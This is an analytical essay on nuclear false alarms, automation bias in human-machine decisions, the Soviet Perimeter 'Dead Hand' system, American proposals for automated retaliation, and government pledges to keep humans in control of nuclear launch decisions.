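In each of the three main alarms, people correctly decided that no attack was under way. The table compares the evidence they had and the steps that would have remained before a launch if they had decided otherwise.

| | NORAD, November 1979 | Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | Norwegian rocket, January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error arose | Test data entered the live warning computers | The satellite system took sunlight, probably reflected from clouds, for missiles | The radar tracked a real rocket correctly, but it resembled a Trident and the crew did not know about Norway's notice |
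| What contradicted the warning | Working satellites and radars had detected nothing | There were only five missiles, the reliability rating looked too good and, much later, no warheads had arrived | The rocket would land far from Russia, satellites showed no ICBM launches and relations with the United States were good |
| Who judged it | Officers at several command posts, then senior officers on a conference call | Petrov, and possibly officers above him | Officers in the warning forces, and perhaps Yeltsin and his two most senior defence officials |
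| How long it took | Under six minutes | Minutes to report a malfunction, 23 to be sure | Eight to ten minutes in most accounts |
| What remained before a launch | A conference with the president, his decision and the launch procedure | At least three levels of command, the political leaders, the preliminary command and probably a wait for detonations | The leaders' permission, action by the General Staff and probably a wait for detonations |

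The human check in these cases had up to five parts. People consulted evidence the machine had not used, doubted the instrument, asked whether the reported attack made sense, weighed the consequences of a mistake, and waited.

### The parts of the check

Other evidence showed that the November 1979 alarm was false, because the attack appeared in the computers but not in the sensor data. In 1995 the Russians could compare the radar track with satellite observations of the American missile fields.

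Petrov had much less to consult. According to Chatham House, he checked readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the warning. The usual explanation is that the sun, the clouds and one satellite happened to line up. That is hard to reconcile with the matching readings, unless the computer that handled all the satellites' data was also at fault. If this account is right, Petrov had to discount additional readings that supported the warning.

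He could do that because he doubted the instrument. Chatham House adds that he first became suspicious because the warning's reliability rating was so high. An officer who knew less about the software might have taken the same rating as a reason to trust the warning. In June 1980 American officers had a more obvious reason for doubt, because different command posts were receiving different numbers. In 1995 the radar was accurate, so doubting it would not have helped.

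Petrov also asked whether the attack made sense. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and would not come from a single base. A lone rocket in peacetime also looked odd to the Russians in 1995. But the simulation of November 1979 would have passed this test, because its designers had copied the attack that American officers expected. An enemy could also exploit the test by starting with a small attack. In 1995, some feared a single missile meant to blind Russia's radars. In a crisis, almost any attack seems more plausible, so this part of the check weakens as the danger increases.

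There is less evidence that anyone weighed the consequences during an alarm. American commanders had weighed some of them in advance, by letting bomber crews and command aircraft move on weak evidence while leaving a launch to the president. Petrov thought an attack was as likely as not but still reported a malfunction, so probability alone cannot explain his choice. He presumably thought that wrongly confirming an attack would be worse than wrongly denying one.

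Waiting can turn weak evidence into strong evidence, because a real attack will eventually show up on other sensors or on the ground. Petrov became sure only by waiting, and in 1995 waiting let Russian officers work out where the rocket would land. This part of the check works only if nobody has to fire before the evidence arrives.

In 1979 and 1995, several people had the evidence needed to reject the warning. In 1983, the judgement at the control centre rested largely on one man, Petrov, who according to Chatham House was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Bruce Blair, who had met him, believed that Petrov "had not been trained and conditioned to respond to warnings by checking ...". Most of Petrov's reasons for rejecting the warning came from his own knowledge of the system, so another officer following the same procedures could easily have reported an attack.

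Hart and Goldwater had raised this problem in 1980. They thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, when officers would be under great pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one to cover every situation. They asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement. A checklist can require an officer to look at the direct sensor data, as Strategic Air Command's did after June 1980, but it is much harder to write one that tells the officer when to distrust a high reliability rating.

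### Deferring to the machine

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or warning, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not report it. A warning officer would make the first kind of error by accepting a false alarm and the second by overlooking a real attack.

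*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both errors. She and two colleagues published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map so they could respond to 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

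The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these on average, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave six false instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid followed about 65 per cent of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid's frequent help with ordinary events outweighed the mistakes it caused. A similar computer could improve the daily work of a missile-warning centre and still make officers worse at handling the rare false report of an attack.

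Students who thought the aid was less reliable made fewer mistakes. Petrov, similarly, knew Oko's faults and was ready to disbelieve it. But the experiment cannot show whether doubting the aid made students more careful, because more attentive students would also have noticed more of its failures.

Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire. Almost all shut down an engine anyway, although they later said the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The result is a reason for caution about Soviet and American plans that relied on leaders waiting for confirmation, though the pilots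 were responding to a danger they had trained for and could deal with at once.

Later experiments used AI advice in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

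People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them judge it better. These percentages include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how willing people were to follow AI advice, not how often it misled them.

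Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Counting trials in which the AI's advice was correct, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

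The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. This result is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But the analysis used 516 trials for the cadets, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind that the design would have produced. The analysis therefore seems to include many trials in which the respondent's first answer was already right and needed no change.

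The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, whether it was an AI or a person. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it makes the adviser's rare mistakes harder to catch. The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, though the experiment cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers judging pictures with no lives at stake, and the experiment did not test whether they would miss something the AI had failed to report.

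Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine experiments and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their normal work, perhaps because they had more reason to check the advice. Warning officers are experts with strong reason to check, but they have never handled a real nuclear attack and can practise recognising one only in drills.

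### When people with weapons misjudged

Several military accidents show both kinds of failure. Horowitz and Kahn describe two from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from enemy had failed. Established army practice also favoured the automatic settings, so the operators were poorly placed to catch the error.

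In July 1988 the opposite happened on the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code while crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. In both accounts, people under stress acted on a mistaken belief that they were under attack, despite accurate data.

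The Soviet Air Defence Forces made a similar mistake on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. According to Chatham House, they were tracking an American reconnaissance aircraft near Kamchatka when a South Korean airliner strayed across its path, and they mistook the airliner for the military aircraft. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but the controllers did not change their minds, and he was ordered to fire. Petrov's alarm would have passed through the same forces' command centre on its way to the General Staff. Podvig argues that officers above Petrov could have recognised the error, but the airliner case shows that they might still have missed it.

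On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved its equipment without realigning it properly, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. They also reported that the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. Their government had denied responsibility for three days, but if the account is accurate, higher command provided no protection once communications failed.

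A person can also create a false alarm when the machines have detected nothing. On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. A supervisor had begun an unannounced drill with a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "this is not a drill". The worker later said he had believed the attack was real. He confirmed the alert when the software prompted him to. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

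The shootdowns probably overstate how readily people would launch nuclear missiles. An air-defence crew may have only a minute or two to decide and may die if it waits too long, so it will fire on weaker evidence. A mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm, and a country with submarines at sea could wait and still retaliate. But the conditions that contributed to the shootdowns, such as fear of an attack, little time and poor communications, would also be present in a nuclear crisis.

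### Two officers reading the same screen

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether adding a second person reduces these errors, using the same kind of simulated flight with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Pairs were as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid had not announced and to follow its false instructions. The second student also had arithmetic to do, so the experiment did not test a person whose only job was to check the first.

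The experiment also compared ways of training the students. Those who received the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six false instructions. Telling students about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced this to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no clear effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

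A second officer helps most when the two officers make different mistakes. Suppose an officer working alone would accept one false alarm in 10. If a second officer's mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 100. Now suppose 5 per cent of false alarms produce a display so convincing that any officer would believe it. If each officer still accepted one false alarm in 10 overall, and their mistakes on the remaining alarms were independent, both would accept about 5.3 per cent of all false alarms. The second officer would then cut the error rate by about half instead of nine-tenths.

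Two officers, like two sensors, can agree because of a shared cause. Officers who read the same screen share its errors, and those with the same training are likely to share assumptions about what an attack looks like. A junior officer may also hesitate to contradict a senior one, or each may assume that the other has checked.

In the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's computers sent the same false warning to several command posts, so the agreement between their displays was not evidence of a real attack. Officers could discover the mistake only from data that came directly from the sensors. A second officer is therefore most useful when they have a separate source of data and can reach a conclusion before hearing the first officer's.

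### How little the survival record proves

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, which might seem to show that the human check is reliable. But few alarms went far enough to test it. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 make six. Let f be the chance that the check fails during a serious alarm, and assume that f is the same each time and that the alarms are independent. The chance of six successes in a row is then (1 − f)⁶. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of f that six successes do not rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

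f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39 per cent.

A check that failed 39 per cent of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through six alarms without a launch. This does not mean that the check fails that often, or even that it probably fails often. Showing that the failure rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300 serious alarms without a launch.

The limit also depends heavily on which alarms are counted. Adding the two threat assessment conferences of 1978, whose causes Hart and Goldwater did not describe, lowers it to 31 per cent. Counting all 999 American conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983 lowers it to 0.3 per cent, but many of those concerned Soviet test launches that officers could easily dismiss. Including any secret alarms that ended safely would lower it too.

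There is almost no evidence of how a national leader would respond to a false alarm. None of the American alarms led to a conference with the president, there is no good evidence that Petrov's alarm reached the Soviet leaders, and Yeltsin's part in 1995 is doubtful. That leaves at most one success, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. If Yeltsin's case is excluded, the record sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

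A failure might also have left nobody to record it. Suppose that the check failed in 39 per cent of serious alarms, and that there was only a one in 10 chance that anyone would be left to compile the record after a nuclear war. Someone looking back on the six alarms would then have about a 35 per cent chance of finding no launch, compared with 5 per cent if war had no effect on whether anyone was left to look. If nobody could survive a failure, any record that existed would show no launches, however bad the check was.

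The one in 10 figure is only an illustration, and a nuclear war could well leave people able to write its history. One could also object that survival is evidence that the check works, so survivors should not discount that evidence. Accepting this objection entirely only returns the limit to its original 39 per cent.

Even a correct decision can be weak evidence of how people would act next time. In November 1983 Soviet forces raised their readiness during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response, and his commander agreed. The decision probably helped to calm the situation, but Chatham House reports that Perroots acted largely on instinct and did not know the full scale of the Soviet alert. He later wrote that, had he known, "I am uncertain what advice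 I would have given."

Defenders of the system reply that near misses show that its layers of protection work. Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June 1980 alarms that "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines' errors. They also stressed that senior leaders controlled the many further steps between starting the bombers' engines and sending the bombers to attack. The figures give this reply some support. Of the 999 conferences on possible threats, only six led to a threat assessment conference, and none of those six led to a missile attack conference, as one would expect if each layer stopped most of the errors that reached it.

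The success of the early layers is weaker evidence that the later ones would work. The alarms that officers dismiss quickly tend to be the easy ones, so those that reach the next level are harder to recognise as false. If a false alarm reached the president through the normal procedure, NORAD's commander would already have judged that an attack was possible. The president would have the least time to examine the evidence, and no president has yet had to decide whether to launch during a false alarm.

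## The case for automatic retaliation, and how Perimeter works

A person who can stop a launch during a false alarm can also stop one during a real attack, or may die before they can order retaliation. Human discretion can therefore look like a weakness to anyone trying to deter an enemy. The remedy would be a precommitted response, which would follow an attack without a new decision. The Soviet Union came closest to building a system for this with Perimeter, its backup for transmitting launch orders. Some American analysts have proposed a system that would go further.

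### Why an enemy might doubt the threat

A nuclear threat deters only if the enemy believes it. A leader has good reason to threaten retaliation before an attack but much less reason to carry it out afterwards. Firing back would not save the people already killed, and it would kill millions more, most of whom had no part in the attack. It might destroy weapons the enemy had held back, but a leader with few surviving missiles could reasonably decide that retaliating served no purpose. An enemy who expected that decision might risk attacking, or might try to kill the leaders before they could decide.

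The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make its threats more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* notes, following Schelling and others, that someone trying to deter an opponent may, surprisingly, do better by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. A leader who cannot call off retaliation, for example, does not have to persuade anyone that he would want to carry it out.

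In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn took this logic to its limit with an imaginary "doomsday machine". If a computer detected a certain number of nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off enough bombs to destroy all human life. Kahn did not recommend building it. It would be an excellent deterrent, but nobody could accept the consequences if it failed.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, found a related problem in the leader's own intentions. He considered a defender who can prevent a terrible, unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens. With so much at stake, it could be right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out. But a rational and good person could not sincerely form it, knowing there would be every reason not to act when the time came. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, agreed that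 it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to fulfil. Philosopher David Gauthier argued instead that if forming the intention is rational, so is acting on it.

An automatic system avoids this problem because nobody has to intend to retaliate once the attack has happened. The leader only has to switch the system on beforehand, when doing so might still prevent the attack. The moral difficulty then lies in that decision, because the leader knowingly creates a risk of killing people by mistake.

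Schelling also gave a reason to think automation is unnecessary. He argued that a threat can work even if it "leaves something to chance", because the enemy cannot be sure that events will stay under control. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from a successful strike and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The attacker should expect a net loss if the chance of retaliation is above about 1 per cent. Making retaliation certain would therefore deter little more if the enemy already thought it fairly likely. The case for automation is strongest when an enemy believes that one strike could almost certainly prevent a response.

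### How Perimeter passes on a launch order

Soviet planners feared exactly this kind of strike. Perimeter's details are still secret, so accounts rely mainly on former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them. Bruce Blair published the first, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), in the New York Times. David Hoffman later described the system in *The Dead Hand*. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains how it fits into the wider command system. Together, they suggest the following sequence:

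1. The leadership issues the preliminary command, normally after the early-warning system has reported an attack. Hoffman calls this step the "permission sanction", according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. Blair reported that the message includes part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles.
2. Duty officers take their places in a deep bunker, inside hardened concrete globes.
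3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* lists light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure among the things they measure.
4. The system checks whether the bunker can still reach the General Staff. If it can, the officers wait for orders. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shuts down if the link survives and there are no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour.
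5. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the officers in the bunker.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the country for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order and codes.
7. Surviving missiles receive the signal and launch without any action by their own crews.

Podvig points out that Perimeter, strictly speaking, is only the rockets and the equipment that sends the order. It is one of several backup channels, and the bunkers and airborne command posts that could use it belong to the wider command system. The name "Dead Hand" usually refers to the whole arrangement.

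The Soviet Union tested the last two steps on 13 November 1984. Blair wrote that American intelligence tracked two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what seemed an unremarkable test. The first, a command rocket, relayed an order to the second, an SS-18 ICBM in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Blair says the command rocket left from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, while the Russian news outlet RBC places its launch near Polotsk, in Belarus. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

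American planners dealt with the same problem by relying more on people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation under similar conditions, including lost contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed these arrangements were still in effect in 1993.

### How much the officers decided

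In Blair's first account, a small team in the bunker would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was "totally automated". His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Yarynich later clarified that people in the bunker made the final decision, and that the process became automatic after they had launched the command rockets.

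Soviet designers had considered removing that decision. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* summarises an account of one such design from Podvig's book on the Russian nuclear forces. Leaders would have activated Perimeter in advance, and the rockets would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The designers dropped this version because the process might have been impossible to stop once it had begun. An enemy may still hope that leaders will switch off an automatic system if they can do so easily, but making it hard to switch off may leave leaders unable to correct a mistake.

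The idea came up again in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system to automatic mode during a crisis and told the enemy they had done so. His complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not operating Perimeter automatically at the time.

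It is less clear whether the system could have worked that way. Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", but in 2026 he wrote that an automatic capability had existed in the 1980s. He may mean that the equipment allowed an automatic response but the Soviet leadership never used that capability, which would fit Belyakov's memorandum.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a machine acts at this stage. If an officer's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, wiring the light directly to the key changes very little. He worries more about the earlier steps, when people judge the warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

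This is persuasive if the officer would always obey the light, but officers have not always followed orders. Podvig recounts a story from Yarynich's book in which the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Khodorkovsky dates the incident to the 1970s, before Perimeter existed. It shows that officers could doubt even a properly transmitted order. But officers in a sealed bunker after a nuclear explosion, cut off from their superiors, would have far less information to help them question the light. According to the National Security Archive, Blair also disliked how much the arrangement automated and how few people would control the launch.

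### What Russia has now

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev mentioned the "Dead Hand" in a message aimed at Donald Trump.

In September 2026 an investigation by three news organisations revealed large-scale construction at one of the system's command posts, Object 1335, inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used Russian procurement records to show that the defence ministry began placing thousands of orders for the site in 2018. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists the investigation's totals as at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 km of electrical cable. The documents mention at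 least 24 underground chambers.

The evidence of construction is strong, but Podvig rejects the claim that Russia has "reactivated" the system. He argues that nobody had switched it off and that protecting a reserve command post is a normal part of maintaining nuclear forces. The investigators found a unit history showing that work on the site began in 1982 and has continued under Russian presidents. According to The Insider, a Russian colonel wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. That could describe new equipment joining a system already in service.

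Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on Perimeter and later on its upgrade, wrote that the system can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, an officer still makes the final decision, while in automatic mode, once the leadership has activated the system, it can launch without an officer's decision. Khalin is well placed to know what the equipment can do, but his articles do not show that Russia has ever put it in automatic mode or plans to.

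### Waiting instead of launching on warning

Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely. Yarynich argued that it protected against hasty decisions by Soviet leaders. A leader who received a missile warning might otherwise have feared that if he waited, he would be killed before he could retaliate. Perimeter allowed him to issue the preliminary command and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. If the warning was false, no warheads would arrive and the command rockets would stay in their silos.

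Perimeter reduced what a leader stood to lose by waiting, so he needed to be more certain of an attack before firing early. None of the three main false alarms involved a nuclear explosion, so none could have met Perimeter's conditions for launch. A mistaken launch was still possible, but several things would have to go wrong together. For example, an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion might coincide with a communications failure after leaders had issued the preliminary command in a crisis.

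This benefit depended on the leaders trusting the system, and the enemy did not need to know about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so before Blair described it in 1993, it could reassure Soviet leaders but do little to deter an American attack. Belyakov's proposal to notify the enemy would have corrected this.

Yarynich's argument is plausible, but it supports waiting and reliable communications more than it supports automation. Officers authorized to act after confirmed explosions could give leaders much of the same reassurance. The argument also does not support a machine that fires before any warhead has landed.

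### How rare mistakes would have to be

A break-even calculation shows how reliable an automatic system would have to be. Let q be the yearly chance of an enemy attack if people keep their discretion, r the share of those attacks that automation would prevent, and m the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that automation would add. If an attack and a mistaken launch would do equal harm, automation is worthwhile only when

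m < r × q.

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 per year. Even if automation prevented every attack, it could remove no more risk than that. To reduce the overall risk, it would therefore have to add less than one mistake per 1,000 years on average. If it prevented only some attacks, its added mistakes would have to be rarer still.

| What automation achieves | Added mistaken launches must be rarer than |
|---|---|
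| Prevents every attack | Once in 1,000 years |
| Prevents half of attacks | Once in 2,000 years |
| Prevents one attack in 10 | Once in 10,000 years |

The share prevented, r, is probably small for a country with missile submarines at sea, because its enemy already has to expect retaliation. It could be much larger for a country whose leaders and weapons an enemy could destroy in one strike.

The formula also leaves out a cost. When deterrence fails, an automatic system retaliates even if a person would have held back. Suppose that an attack does 1 unit of harm, that retaliation adds another, and that a mistaken launch leads to a full exchange and does 2. Suppose also that a person would retaliate after half of all attacks, so the expected harm with discretion is 1.5q a year. If automation prevented half of attacks, the rest would do 0.5q × 2 = q. That leaves room for 0.5q of harm from mistakes,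 or

m < 0.5q / 2 = 0.25q.

The limit then becomes once in 4,000 years instead of once in 2,000. A government that gave no weight to deaths in the enemy's country would calculate a more lenient limit.

A crisis strengthens the case for automation. If the chance of attack rose to 1 per cent in a month, automation that prevented every attack could be worthwhile even with up to a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken launch that month. This is the best argument for switching a system on only in a crisis, as Belyakov proposed. But some attacks in a crisis would come from fear of being struck first, and an automatic system that might misfire could give an enemy more reason for that fear. Automation might then prevent few attacks or even provoke some.

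The condition that triggers a launch matters most. A machine that launched at each of NORAD's six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983 would have exceeded the most generous limit in the table by a factor of more than 800. Requiring confirmation from the independent second sensor in the earlier example would reduce mistaken launches to about one in 1,200 years, just inside that limit. If the two sensors shared a cause of error, as in the same example, there would be about one mistaken launch in 106 years.

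A system that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating could do much better. If it replaced a more error-prone human launch-on-warning procedure, m would be negative and the change would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody, though most of the gain would again come from waiting.

Nobody could confirm from experience that an automatic system met the limit, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that mistakes happened less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without a mistake. Engineers could test individual parts and run simulations, but only for the kinds of failure they had thought of.

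### The American "dead hand" debate

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States might need an automatic system because new weapons were leaving the president too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection. Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president could choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

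Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place missiles close to its enemies so that they had equally little time to respond. They thought all three had serious drawbacks. They admitted that AI had many failures too, and wrote that their main concern was how that time was shrinking, not which solution the government chose.

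Critics quickly compared the proposal to the Soviet system, as Field (2019) did in *Strangelove redux* for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But Lowther and McGiffin had themselves pointed out that their system would assess the incoming threat and choose a response, whereas Perimeter was mainly a way to pass on an order after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the danger. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had threatened Washington for decades, and American missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. O'Brien also thought an automatic system would be least reliable when it was most needed, because an enemy would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors once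 fighting began. He preferred mobile command posts, an Air Force One that could refuel in flight, or sealed "letters of last resort" telling submarine commanders what to do if the government had been destroyed. All of these would make a strike on the leadership less useful while leaving people in control.

Lowther and McGiffin revised their design five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. The president would study possible attacks soon after taking office and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In a crisis, the president could warn the enemy and then switch on automatic mode, in which the system would authorise the response by itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would go to a person.

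Choosing responses calmly in advance helps because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might otherwise face the decision for the first time with only minutes to make it. But a president can plan only the response to a real attack and cannot determine in advance whether a future warning will be real. The proposed safeguard would not solve this problem, because algorithms that use the same sensor data can make the same mistake. If they disagree, the decision returns to a person, who may have too little time according to the argument for building the system. Lowther and McGiffin credit Perimeter with letting Soviet leaders ride out an attack, but the automatic mode they propose would respond to incoming weapons, removing the chance to wait.

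The proposal has found little support. In the *PONI Live Debate* held by CSIS, a Washington research institute, even the speaker who defended AI in almost all of the nuclear command system excluded automatic authority to release weapons.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while others read that people controlled the launch. The automatic threat made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and made the politicians nine points more likely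 to support backing down.

But the politicians did not find the automatic threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the threat may have made them less sure of the risk, and therefore more cautious. The survey also told respondents that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system existed without revealing how it worked, and would have an incentive to bluff.

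The scenario also shows that an aggressor could use automation to protect a conquest, not only to deter an attack on itself. Schwartz and Horowitz still advise NATO countries against automating their own launches, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias. They recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would also give a country less reason for an automatic system.

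## AI in nuclear warning and command, and what governments have promised

Lowther and McGiffin would let AI authorise a launch, but most governments that have spoken on the subject have promised to leave that decision to people. AI is more likely to be used earlier, to classify sensor data, assess an attack and pass on messages. The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 all arose at the warning stage, yet several of the promises do not mention that stage.

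### What is publicly known about current use

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts a system as AI if it learned from large datasets instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Much of the older nuclear automation would probably not qualify. Oko's computer compared each bright spot with the known features of a rocket, and Perimeter could work by checking a few fixed conditions.

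Nuclear-armed states seldom disclose how their command systems work, so there is little firm evidence of AI in service. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. This suggests that both countries have gone beyond discussion, but "nuclear-related" is a broad term and she was not describing a particular system.

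There is better evidence that governments want the option of using AI in nuclear warning and command. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the American law on the subject, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the law allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. American, British and French diplomats opposed a 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command partly because it ignored the possible benefits, and RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar. Neither the law nor the diplomats' objections show that any such equipment exists.

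Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He was talking about military operations in general. For Russia, the closest evidence is Khalin's description of an automatic mode in the upgraded Perimeter, but that mode could run on fixed rules rather than AI. The system Lowther and McGiffin suggest, which would both identify an attack and order the response, remains a proposal.

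### What the promises cover

The main commitments differ in how much of the chain they cover.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover warning? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Yes | None; a later president can change the policy |
| British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" | Yes | None; national policy |
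| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None; a political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for 2025 | The actions that carry out the president's decision | Not explicitly | A statement of policy in an enacted law |
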